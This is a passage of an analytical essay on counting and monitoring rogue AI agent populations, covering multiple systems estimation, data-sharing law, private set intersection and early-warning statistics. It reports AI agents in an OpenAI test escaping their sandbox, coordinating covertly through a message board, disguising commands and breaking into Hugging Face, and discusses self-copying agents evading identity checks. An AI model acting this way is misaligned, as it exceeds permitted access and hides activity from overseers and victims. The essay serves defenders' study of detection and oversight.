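*Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) presented the method to a wider audience. In *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues disputed that the method could reliably estimate the number of undetected victims, but they thought accurate records of known victims were useful for comparing places and tracking changes over time.

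Silverman's own later work supports part of the criticism. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) found that a small proportion of the possible models gave "rather different answers" and that other selection methods might choose one of them. The answers differed mostly because the models treated links between lists differently. A confidence interval from one model leaves out this uncertainty. Silverman proposed a Bayesian method that gave stable results on four datasets, but stable results can still be wrong if all the lists miss the same people. In ONS's *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), Silverman called the original estimate "always tentative".

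Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested such methods on parts of the data where the true number is known. A simple test of this kind, using Silverman's figures, treats everyone on one list as the whole population. Charities knew of 68 of the 1,169 people on the police list, government bodies knew of 81, and five were known to both. The two-list formula gives 1,102, only 6% too low. The same test on the 807 people known to government bodies gives 405, about half the true number. Both results depend on the same five people, so chance could explain the difference, but they show how little the data can confirm.

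The UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner later supported a review of methods, the Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*. The reviewers wrote in Policing Insight that the two best approaches were multiple systems estimation and carefully designed surveys. They thought the 2014 estimate followed standard principles more closely than later ones, but that the country needed a new estimate because the law now counts more offences as modern slavery. Their verdict isn't fully independent, because Silverman worked at the Rights Lab when the 2019 paper came out.

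### Designing lists that defenders could trust

An estimate of a rogue AI population would be most credible if one of the lists came from a random audit, which would give every unit the same chance of being found. The other list could then come from ordinary detection, despite its blind spots. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts and 1,000 rogue ones, an audit of 150,000 accounts would find about 15. If ordinary detection had found 200, including three of those 15, the estimate would be 1,000. But an overlap of two or four would give 1,500 or 750, so the provider would need a much larger audit for a precise estimate. The estimate would also cover only that provider's accounts.

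Without an audit, defenders would need at least three lists, preferably from organisations that look for different traces. With two lists, an analyst can't tell a small population from a large one in which the lists are strongly linked. A third list lets a model estimate the links between pairs, but the model must still assume that there are no more complicated links. If several models fit the data about equally well, analysts should publish the full range of estimates.

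Defenders would also have to search during the same few days and agree, before comparing their lists, on what counts as one unit and how to match entries. Each organisation should record where it first heard of an agent, so that analysts can leave out tip-offs from the other organisations. Analysts would have to remove these entries whether or not they matched another list. Harmless test agents could help check the matching, since whoever planted them would know which entries referred to the same one.

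A single list gives only the minimum number of units, and it can grow because defenders have become better at searching. Defenders can detect this with a second list. Suppose that a year after the original example, the cloud company lists 300 units instead of 200, the security firm again lists 150, and 45 are on both. The company's list has grown by 50%, but the estimate is still 1,000, because the company now finds 30% of the firm's units instead of 20%. If tip-offs had doubled the overlap in both years, both estimates would be 500, which is too low, but they would still correctly show no growth. If the tip-offs had started only in the second year, the estimate would have fallen from 1,000 to 500 even though the population hadn't changed.

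## Who holds the data and why they are hard to combine

Overlapping lists are useful only if the organisations that hold them are able and willing to compare them. Many companies and governments would hold some records of a rogue AI population, but most would see only one part of what an agent does.

| Holder | What it sees | What it misses | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Requests, accounts and sometimes an agent's reasoning | Agents that run open-weight models | Customers' privacy, trade secrets, fear of lawsuits |
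| Model-hosting firms | Uploads and downloads of weights | Copies that pass directly between machines | Privacy, and downloads without a login |
| Cloud companies | Rented servers, their traffic and who pays | Most of what runs inside a server | Customer contracts |
| Network operators | Which addresses connect, when and for how long | Encrypted content, and which machine behind a router sent it | Communications privacy law |
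| Domain registrars | Who registered a name, and when | Agents that need no domain name | Privacy law, and false registration details |
| Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Payments and account holders | Agents that pay nothing or use someone else's account | Bank secrecy |
| Security firms | Attacks on their clients and decoys | Everyone else's networks | Client contracts, and the commercial value of the data |
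| Victims | The break-in, if they kept logs | Who attacked them, and who else was hit | Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits |
| Governments | Reports, seized servers and intelligence | Anything nobody reports | Official secrecy, borders |

Suppose one agent earns $2,000 from a scam, uses the money to rent a server, registers a domain name, downloads a model and breaks into a company. The bank has an account number, the cloud company a customer number, the registrar a domain name, the model-hosting firm an internet address, and the victim a stolen password. If all five reported a suspected rogue agent to a central office, the office would count five agents unless somebody could connect the records.

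Privacy law makes companies cautious about sharing such records, even where it allows them to. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that even a changing internet address can be personal data. American law generally stops communications companies from volunteering customers' records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies.

Companies also worry that their records could become evidence against them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks by its agents. The state alleges that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Other developers may conclude that publishing detailed accounts of their own incidents is risky.

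National borders also make records hard to combine. Palisade's chain of self-copying agents passed through four countries in under three hours, so four legal systems would have governed the records of even that tiny population. Some countries holding such records may not trust one another. NDTV reports that China's state security minister called advanced American models a potential threat to China's critical infrastructure. In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator told developers to get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Chinese companies may therefore come to hold useful records, but American defenders might never see them.

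### One attack, two investigations

The best-documented case of split records is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents must exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

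Hugging Face saw the intrusion, while OpenAI held the logs of the agents responsible. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Discloses the attack | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | Gets an alert about agents inside its own systems, but sees no connection |
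| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were involved |

On 20 July, Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an account at another company that OpenAI's agents had used to store files. Both matched OpenAI's records exactly, so the companies could make the connection within a day of OpenAI's alert. If the agents had used different credentials and accounts for each step, making the connection might have taken much longer.

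Until then, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know which model was behind them, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

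OpenAI had relevant records much earlier, but the people who saw them did not combine them. Agents began leaving one another messages in Artifactory in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another investigation found that somebody had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

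### Why only OpenAI could count the agents

The incident produced several counts, and they differ enormously.

| What somebody counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Attack actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 |
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Hugging Face data-processing workers on which agents ran code | 41 |
| User credentials that one agent posted for the others | 14 |

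Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about four and a half days and refers throughout to "the agent". This was a reasonable reading of what the company could see, because the 17,600 actions could have come from one agent acting every 22 seconds or from 700 agents taking about 25 actions each. Much of the reconstruction relied on logs that Hugging Face had retrieved from a third party's machine, which the agents had used as a base. If the agents had erased those logs, the company would have had an even less complete record.

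Hugging Face's data showed more clearly when the attack grew and shrank. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 1,135 reconstructed actions on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The agents' messages to one another, a separate set of records, also peaked on 11 July. However, the sevenfold rise in actions from 10 to 11 July doesn't mean that seven times as many agents took part.

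The counts of agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company keeps a transcript of each agent's run, so the investigators had a separate record for every agent, which Hugging Face lacked.

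Tens of thousands of agents were running, and most had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI searched their transcripts for the address of the main message board and found 1,196 that mentioned it. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this sample that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

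This check resembles capture-recapture on a small scale, and it worked because one company held both sets of records in compatible form. It could not detect agents that had communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found some communication elsewhere but thought it was a small share of the total.

Even these records were not entirely reliable. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it was running, although the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

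Defenders could not expect records like these for a rogue population. If similar agents ran open-weight models on hijacked machines, no company would hold their transcripts, and investigators would have only the victims' lists of what the agents did.

### Access on the developer's terms

OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators access and decided what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the official start at 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

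The investigators' charts cover only the agreed period, which ends on 13 July. They leave out 19 July, when agents in other test runs broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them using material that the earlier agents had left behind. Activity on the message board drops sharply towards the end of the charts, so anyone who took them for a complete record would think the trouble was over. Activity also fell earlier in the period because many agents stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why.

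Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report blamed OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Compulsory access would remove the developer's control over the scope, but it would still cover only the records that the developer had kept.

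### How Conficker's opponents pooled their data

Companies have shared data on a hostile population before. In early 2009, Microsoft, security firms, academic researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the Conficker botnet. Like the researchers who took over Torpig, the group worked out in advance which domain names infected machines would contact. It registered or blocked them, and directed many to sinkholes. When a new version of Conficker spread its 50,000 daily names across the domains of more than 100 countries, the group persuaded registries around the world to help.

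The US Department of Homeland Security funded a review of the Conficker Working Group's efforts, which the group published in 2011. The group thought its greatest success was keeping Conficker's author from regaining control of the botnet, and its greatest failure was that millions of machines remained infected. The review also found that the US government had taken little part.

In 2015, the Dutch researchers Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten used six years of the group's sinkhole records, an unusually long series, to compare how fast different countries cleaned up infected machines. No single company's customer records could have supported that comparison. They found that nearly a million machines were still infected, and that the national centres some countries had set up to fight botnets had made no visible difference.

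The group mostly avoided the problem of matching lists because its members shared one set of sinkholes. Machines from every country contacted these sinkholes and left the same kind of record. Defenders could copy this approach if rogue agents relied on a few meeting places that defenders could take over. Otherwise, defenders would have to combine records that different organisations had collected for different purposes.

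### Compulsory reports from banks

In the United States, a bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report within 30 days of detecting a questionable transaction of $5,000 or more. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer, which removes two of the main reasons for not reporting. Banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year.

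Such a large number is a poor measure of the amount of crime. A bank can be fined for failing to report but rarely faces consequences for reporting too much, so it has good reason to file when in doubt. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, law enforcement followed up a median of about 4% of reports. This figure suggests many false alarms, although the institute wants lighter rules and a report can be useful without visible follow-up. If AI companies faced similar penalties, the number of reported agents could rise after every fine.

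The secrecy of these reports would also make counting harder. A bank can't show its reports to a cloud company or a university researcher, so only the government could compare them with other lists. A small agent might not appear in the reports at all, because if it paid $336 a week for one processor, it would take about 15 weeks to spend $5,000.

### American law on sharing cyber threats

The United States also encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability for sharing technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious address, or the defences they used against it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the law was due to expire in September 2025 and that Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026.

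The future of the US cyber threat-sharing law is uncertain. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a campaign by banks, utilities and other industries to keep the law's protections until 2035. The House of Representatives has passed an extension of that length in its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own bill by early November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The protections have already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

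A lapse in the protection for companies that share information could easily distort a time series of sightings. If half the companies stopped sharing when they lost that protection, the number of shared sightings might halve in a month without any change in the number of agents. Defenders would need to record how many companies were taking part, just as they record hours of searching.

Even when the law is in force, companies share what others need to block an attack. A list of 50 malicious addresses helps them do that whether it came from one agent or 500, and nobody has to say how long they searched for it.

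### What AI incident reports would contain

Several newer laws require companies to report AI incidents or cyberattacks. The American cyberattack law, CIRCIA, was passed in 2022, but its reporting requirement takes effect only when the government issues final rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* reports that the government missed an October 2025 deadline and a May 2026 target, then set a new target of September. One security executive estimated that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations.

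| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, such as grave harm to health or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
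| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, on a model close to California's | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, once the rules are final | Many critical infrastructure organisations | Cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |

None of these laws expressly requires a company to count the agents involved or to record how hard it searched for them. A report under SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The Hugging Face attack would have led to one report however many agents it involved.

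The incident might not have qualified, because nobody died or was injured. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' attempts to disguise their commands met that standard.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers comes closer to what defenders would need. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. It also asks them to report related patterns, such as data on near misses. A company could include a count of agents or just describe the pattern in words.

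These laws also have a gap for small open-weight models, where self-copying agents seem most likely to appear. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that copied itself in Palisade's experiment, would have to train on about 600 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Developers of small models have reported using far fewer. The developer of an open-weight model would also probably not know that a copy was running on a hijacked machine. CIRCIA could fill part of the gap because it puts the duty to report on victims, but it leaves out households and most small businesses.

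Lawmakers could make incident reports much more useful by also asking each company how many agents were involved, how it counted them, when they started and stopped, and how many accounts or test runs it searched. Anthropic published most of this information voluntarily after its own incidents. Companies that don't know an answer should be allowed to say so, because forcing them to guess would be worse than leaving the answer blank.

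### A federated monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose a new international organisation, independent of AI developers and of any single country, to bring these records together. Its analysts would start with public information, and national AI safety institutes would help them obtain data that companies keep private. Bollinger and colleagues suggest using philanthropic money to start the organisation, and they say the most valuable step would be to provide steady funding from outside the industry.

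The argument for such a monitor is that cloud companies and model providers have the best view of AI agents, because they see the traffic, but they are not the ones looking for loss of control. Safety researchers mostly don't see that traffic. The monitor would also give researchers one place to agree on definitions and keep a consistent data series for years.

Its weakness is that it could not demand anything. Bollinger and colleagues rate detection of an AI replicating across infrastructure as hard with public information but highly feasible with regulatory access. Safety institutes could help only where companies cooperate or governments give the institutes legal powers. A monitor without access would mostly collect public posts and press reports, as the Loss of Control Observatory already does with posts on X.

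A federated design could ease some of the privacy concerns. Members would keep their own records, run the same search on the same dates and send in only the results. But the monitor would need to know how the members' lists overlap as well as their totals. If three members reported 200, 150 and 90 agents, the number of different agents could be anywhere from 200, if the largest list contained the other two, to 440, if the lists did not overlap.

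A central monitor would also be an attractive target, because a rogue agent that broke into it could learn which other rogue agents defenders had found and which detection methods had worked. This is a good reason to leave detailed records with the members, although doing so makes it harder for the monitor to check for errors.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could make agents easier to identify by checking who their customers are, as banks do. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A verified name could link accounts at several companies, and an account that failed the check would be a lead for investigators. In the 2025 RepliBench tests, AI models struggled to pass such checks but handled other parts of renting a server well.

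An agent could avoid the checks by using a stolen account whose owner had already passed them, by paying someone to open an account, or by renting from a reseller or a provider in a country with laxer rules. Agents on hijacked machines would never face the checks. If 300 of 1,000 agents rented servers directly and 100 of those used stolen accounts, perfect checks on new customers would catch at most 200 agents, and only when they next tried to open an account.

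Strict checks could also push those 200 agents onto hijacked home devices, which are harder for defenders to observe. Millions of legitimate customers would have to hand over identity documents, which thieves could steal. The checks may still be worthwhile for slowing growth, but defenders shouldn't treat a later fall in suspicious accounts as evidence of a smaller population.

### Matching lists without revealing them

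Two companies can use a technique called private set intersection to find out how many entries their lists share without showing each other the lists. Google uses a version of it to warn people about stolen passwords without learning the passwords.

One common method works as follows. Both companies use a public formula, h, to turn each identifier x into a number. The first company raises each number to a secret power a, and the second raises the results to its own secret power b. They then process the second company's list in the opposite order. An identifier on both lists produces the same final value, because

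(h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a

The companies do the arithmetic in a number system where nobody can feasibly work backwards to the secret powers. If the second company shuffles the first company's list before returning it, the first learns how many entries match but not which ones, and a two-list population estimate needs only the number of matches.

The secret powers are essential. If the companies exchanged only h(x) for each internet address, either could apply h to all of the roughly four billion possible IPv4 addresses and see which results matched the values it received. A computer that tested a billion addresses a second would finish in about four seconds.

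But the method finds only exact matches. If one company records a sighting at 14:05 London time and the other records it at 13:05 universal time, the entries will not match unless the companies first convert their times to the same time zone. A company could also cheat by adding guesses to its own list to learn whether a particular customer is on the other company's list. Because nobody can inspect the matched entries, false positives that appear on both lists would be hard to find.

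Private matching would probably have helped in July 2026. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had routinely compared coded lists of compromised credentials, they might have discovered their connection before either called the other. But they still could not have counted the agents that way. One agent posted 14 working user credentials on the message board for others to use, so matching all of them would have given an overlap of 14, although about 700 agents joined the attack.

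## Whether the data could warn of a collapse

If companies and governments managed to pool their records, defenders might get a monthly estimate of a rogue population's size. They could infer from a fall in that estimate that the population had shrunk, but not whether it was close to disappearing. Ecologists have studied fluctuations in the size of populations for signs that they are close to disappearing. Near some kinds of collapse, a population recovers more slowly from setbacks, which can produce early warning signals such as rising variance.

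Such a signal would be useful to defenders. If takedowns had brought a population close to the threshold below which it shrinks by itself, one more large operation might be enough to push it below. A false signal could do more harm than it would in a fishery, where a manager who wrongly expects a collapse loses some of the catch. Defenders who make that mistake may cut their staff and give the agents time to recover.

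### Why a weakened population recovers slowly

Suppose a rogue population usually has about 400 units, because additions and losses balance at that size. Let x(t) be the difference between its size in month t and 400. The simplest model of its fluctuations is

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a month, and the noise is a random shock with standard deviation s. If defenders remove 40 units and a is 0.5, the population will on average be 20 units short after one month and 10 short after two. If a is 0.9, it will be 36 short and then about 32. Near some tipping points, recovery slows as a rises towards 1, the value at which the population stops recovering. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

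When recovery is slow, random shocks pile up. The shocks don't depend on x(t), so the variance in one month is a² times the variance in the month before, plus s². Once the variance has settled at a constant value V, this means V = a²V + s², or

V = s² / (1 − a²)

The autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's value and the next, also rises. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by x(t) and averaging gives aV, and dividing by V gives the autocorrelation, a.

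| a (also the autocorrelation) | Variance when s = 1 | Months until half of a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |

An analyst who can't measure recovery directly can instead calculate the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window, such as the latest 25 months, and check whether both rise as the window moves forward.

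### Water fleas and yeast

Drake and Griffen tested this on laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna* in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010). They gradually worsened the conditions for some populations and kept them constant for others. The worsening conditions eventually took the first group past a tipping point, beyond which extinction was almost certain. Four statistical indicators showed evidence of slowing as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before that point. The populations in constant conditions did not show these patterns.

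Drake and Griffen found the signals less reliable when they looked at the declining populations without comparing them to the second, undisturbed group. Temporary changes from before the conditions worsened were still affecting the signals. Defenders would have no undisturbed rogue population to use for comparison.

Yeast is a closer parallel to the threshold model of AI agents, because yeast cells cooperate. They break down sucrose outside the cell and share the sugar, so a sparse culture can starve where a dense one thrives. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew replicate cultures at different dilution factors. At a dilution factor of 1,000, only a thousandth of the culture goes into fresh medium at each transfer, so dilution acts like a death rate. Nearer the tipping point, the cultures' density fluctuated more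 widely and each fluctuation lasted longer, as the theory predicts. The cultures also became more vulnerable to disturbance. Another proposed signal, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, did not work well in this experiment, according to the review *Network resilience* (2020).

A later yeast study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, found that cultures were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. Its fitted model put the tipping point at about 1,505. It also reports that as a population gets closer to the tipping point, measurements become noisier and researchers have to watch longer to tell whether the population is stable.

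These experiments show that critical slowing down happens in living populations when researchers control the conditions, count accurately and have replicates, but defenders would have only one population to observe, a poor estimate of its size and little control over its conditions.

### What counting errors do to the signal

Suppose defenders observe the true value plus an error with variance v, and the errors in different months are unrelated. The errors add to the variance without adding any connection between months, so

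observed autocorrelation = a × V / (V + v)

The table shows how much of the signal survives when s is 1 and a rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Error variance | Observed autocorrelation | Increase in observed variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 295% |
| 5 | 0.11 to 0.46 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 18% |

With 25 observations, chance typically shifts an estimated autocorrelation by about 0.2. The difference between estimates from two separate windows of 25 has a typical error of about 0.28. With an error variance of 5, the expected rise is 0.36, which defenders might notice but could not be confident about, even after more than four years of monthly counts. With an error variance of 20, the expected rise is only 0.16. Each window would need about 330 monthly counts, or more than 27 years of data, for that rise to be twice its typical error.

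An error variance of 20 is not especially pessimistic. Suppose the population has about 400 units, its monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 35 units, and defenders notice each unit independently with probability p each month. If they estimate the population by dividing their sightings by p, the variance of the error is 400 × (1 − p) / p. Dividing this by 35² converts it to the table's scale, where an error variance of 5 corresponds to noticing about 6% of units a month and 20 corresponds to about 1.6%. The errors will be larger if one leaked key exposes many agents at once.

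### Signals produced by a changing search

A change in detection can produce both signals even when the population is healthy. Suppose the population still has about 400 units, fluctuates with a standard deviation of 40, and has a true autocorrelation of 0.5. If better tools raise the detection probability from 5% to 10%, the variance of monthly sightings rises from 23 to 52, and their autocorrelation rises from 0.09 to 0.15. The population has not changed, but defenders can see more of its fluctuations.

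A gradual improvement in detection has a larger effect. If the population stayed at 400 while the detection probability rose steadily from 5% to 10% over 25 months, sightings would rise from 20 to 40 a month. This trend would make neighbouring months resemble each other, and the autocorrelation over the whole period would be about 0.5. Analysts normally subtract a smooth trend before calculating the signals, which would remove most of this autocorrelation. But detection often changes in jumps, such as when a company starts or stops sharing its logs, and subtracting a smooth trend would leave part of each jump in the data.

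Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* notes that the theory of early warning signals assumes data on how many people are infected at a given time, but the available data are often reports of people who have already received treatment. Defenders could avoid some of the distortion by calculating the signals only from fixed-effort monitoring. However, a small fixed search usually finds fewer agents, so its counts have more random error.

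### Testing the signals on incomplete case counts

Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, tested how well the signals work when many cases go unreported. They simulated a disease in a population of about a million people, with an average of one infection a week arriving from outside. In half the simulations, the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) rose over 20 years from 0 to 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining epidemic, while in the other half it stayed at 0. For each combination of settings, they ran 1,000 simulations of both kinds, then hid some of the cases and grouped the rest into weekly or monthly reports.

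They scored each signal by the probability that it rose more consistently in a randomly chosen emerging epidemic than in a randomly chosen stable one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1 (or 0, if it consistently falls). The variance scored close to 1 under most conditions, even when most cases went unreported. Autocorrelation was less robust. With weekly reports and a disease that lasted a week, it scored 1.00 when every case was reported and 0.83 when fewer than 5% were.

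Reports that arrived in bursts weakened the warning signals more than missing reports did. In the most extreme setting, a week with ten real cases might produce one report on average, but about 95% of such weeks would produce none and a few would produce very many. All the signals performed poorly in that setting if the data were monthly. Brett and colleagues think real disease reports are unlikely to be so erratic. Takedowns of AI agents might be, because a single seized server could expose hundreds of agents after months in which defenders found none.

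The test was easier in two ways than the problem defenders would face. The share of cases reported stayed the same throughout each simulation, so Brett and colleagues did not test a search that improves or gets worse. The disease was also emerging rather than dying out, so the number of cases rose, which raised both the real fluctuations and the random error in the reports. In a collapse, these two effects work against each other.

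For example, suppose defenders detect 5% of units and the population falls from 400 to 200 while the variance of its true size doubles from 1,600 to 3,200. The variance of sightings falls from 23 to 17.5 because there are fewer sightings. An analyst who looked only at this variance would conclude that the population had become more stable.

The test also shows that rising variance can come before growth. If a small rogue population survived only because new agents kept escaping from companies, the variance in its size would rise as the population came close to sustaining itself. In the theory that Brett and colleagues use, the average number of cases is proportional to 1 / (1 − R) and the variance to 1 / (1 − R)², where R is the reproduction number. If the average was 20 and the variance 40 at an R of 0.5, they would rise to 100 and 1,000 at an R of 0.9. Defenders would have to check whether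 the population was rising or falling before they treated rising variance as a sign of collapse.

Research on real epidemics has not settled how reliable early warning signals are. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, a review of studies on the emergence and elimination of diseases, found that papers about similar epidemics disagreed.

### Collapses that happen by chance

Researchers often test early warning signals on historical collapses, checking records of a lake or a climate that changed suddenly to see whether the variance rose beforehand. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that this can make the signals look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so the populations were not approaching a tipping point.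 Still, 266 out of 1,000 collapsed during the simulation because chance fluctuations took them below the threshold.

Boettiger and Hastings then examined only the populations that had collapsed, using data from before each one crossed the threshold. These populations were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation. This is because a stable population always tends to return to its usual size, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick series of losses. Several losses in a row look like autocorrelation, and the unusually large drop raises the variance.

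The title refers to a mistake that prosecutors make. If very few innocent people match a description, it doesn't follow that a person who matches is probably guilty, because a large city may contain several innocent people who do. Similarly, if few stable populations show a strong warning signal, it doesn't follow that a collapse with a strong signal came from worsening conditions. An analyst who looked back at ten rogue populations that had disappeared could find "warnings" in many of them and still be unable to predict the next collapse.

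John Drake, one of the water flea researchers, replied that the bias might be useful. If chance collapses come with a recognisable pattern, defenders of an ecosystem could perhaps use it to forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) answered in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* by simulating a system that has only one stable state and so can't collapse. They selected the runs in which it had strayed unusually far from that state and found the same rise in variance and autocorrelation. The pattern shows that a large fluctuation is under way, not that a collapse will follow. Most populations that start to fall in this way recover. The warning would also be short, because large chance fluctuations, though rare, happen quickly.

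Boettiger and Hastings's answer seems right for forecasting. If a rogue population dropped from 400 to 250 by chance, its variance would rise, but defenders would already have learned as much from the drop itself.

They also tried a less general method, which estimates how fast a population is approaching a tipping point by fitting a model of that process to the data. This estimate did not differ from zero in any of the 266 chance collapses, so the method raised no false alarms there. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two researchers, likewise found that such a method could improve on the common indicators, whose error rates "can be quite severe" even under favourable assumptions. Fitting such a model to rogue agents would require knowing roughly how they gain and lose members, and the theory for that is still rudimentary.

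The signals have performed worse on real data than on laboratory data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that they have limited applicability to records from lakes. A signal can also reflect a real change that is not a collapse. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) compared ecosystem models before catastrophic and gentler changes, and their work suggests that variance and autocorrelation can rise before both. A rogue population might show the same signs and then settle at a somewhat smaller size.

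### How many alarms would be right

Laboratory results give some idea of how often an alarm would be right. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* describes experiments in which researchers reduced the prey of *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, at three different speeds. They scored each signal by the share of real collapses it predicted minus the share of false alarms. The best signals scored about 0.7 when the prey declined slowly and about 0.6 when it declined quickly.

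A score of 0.7 could mean, for instance, that a signal appears before 80% of collapses and in 10% of other periods. If a rogue population is heading for collapse in one period out of 20, then 100 periods would produce four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones, so only about 30% of the alarms would be right. The share would probably be lower in practice, because counts of hidden agents are poor.

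Defenders could use the signals less ambitiously, to compare populations. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience indicators*, suggest that the signals might help to rank ecosystems such as reefs and lakes instead of predicting when one will collapse. If defenders were tracking several separate rogue populations in the same way, they could see which recovered most slowly and aim their next takedowns at it.

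### Whether a rogue population has the right kind of tipping point

Critical slowing down, in which a population recovers from disturbances more slowly as it nears a collapse, requires a stable size for the population to return to. Crawley and Tanaka's model of collaborating agents has a threshold but no such size, because nothing in it limits growth above the threshold. The population either grows without limit or shrinks towards zero, so slowing recovery could not warn of a collapse.

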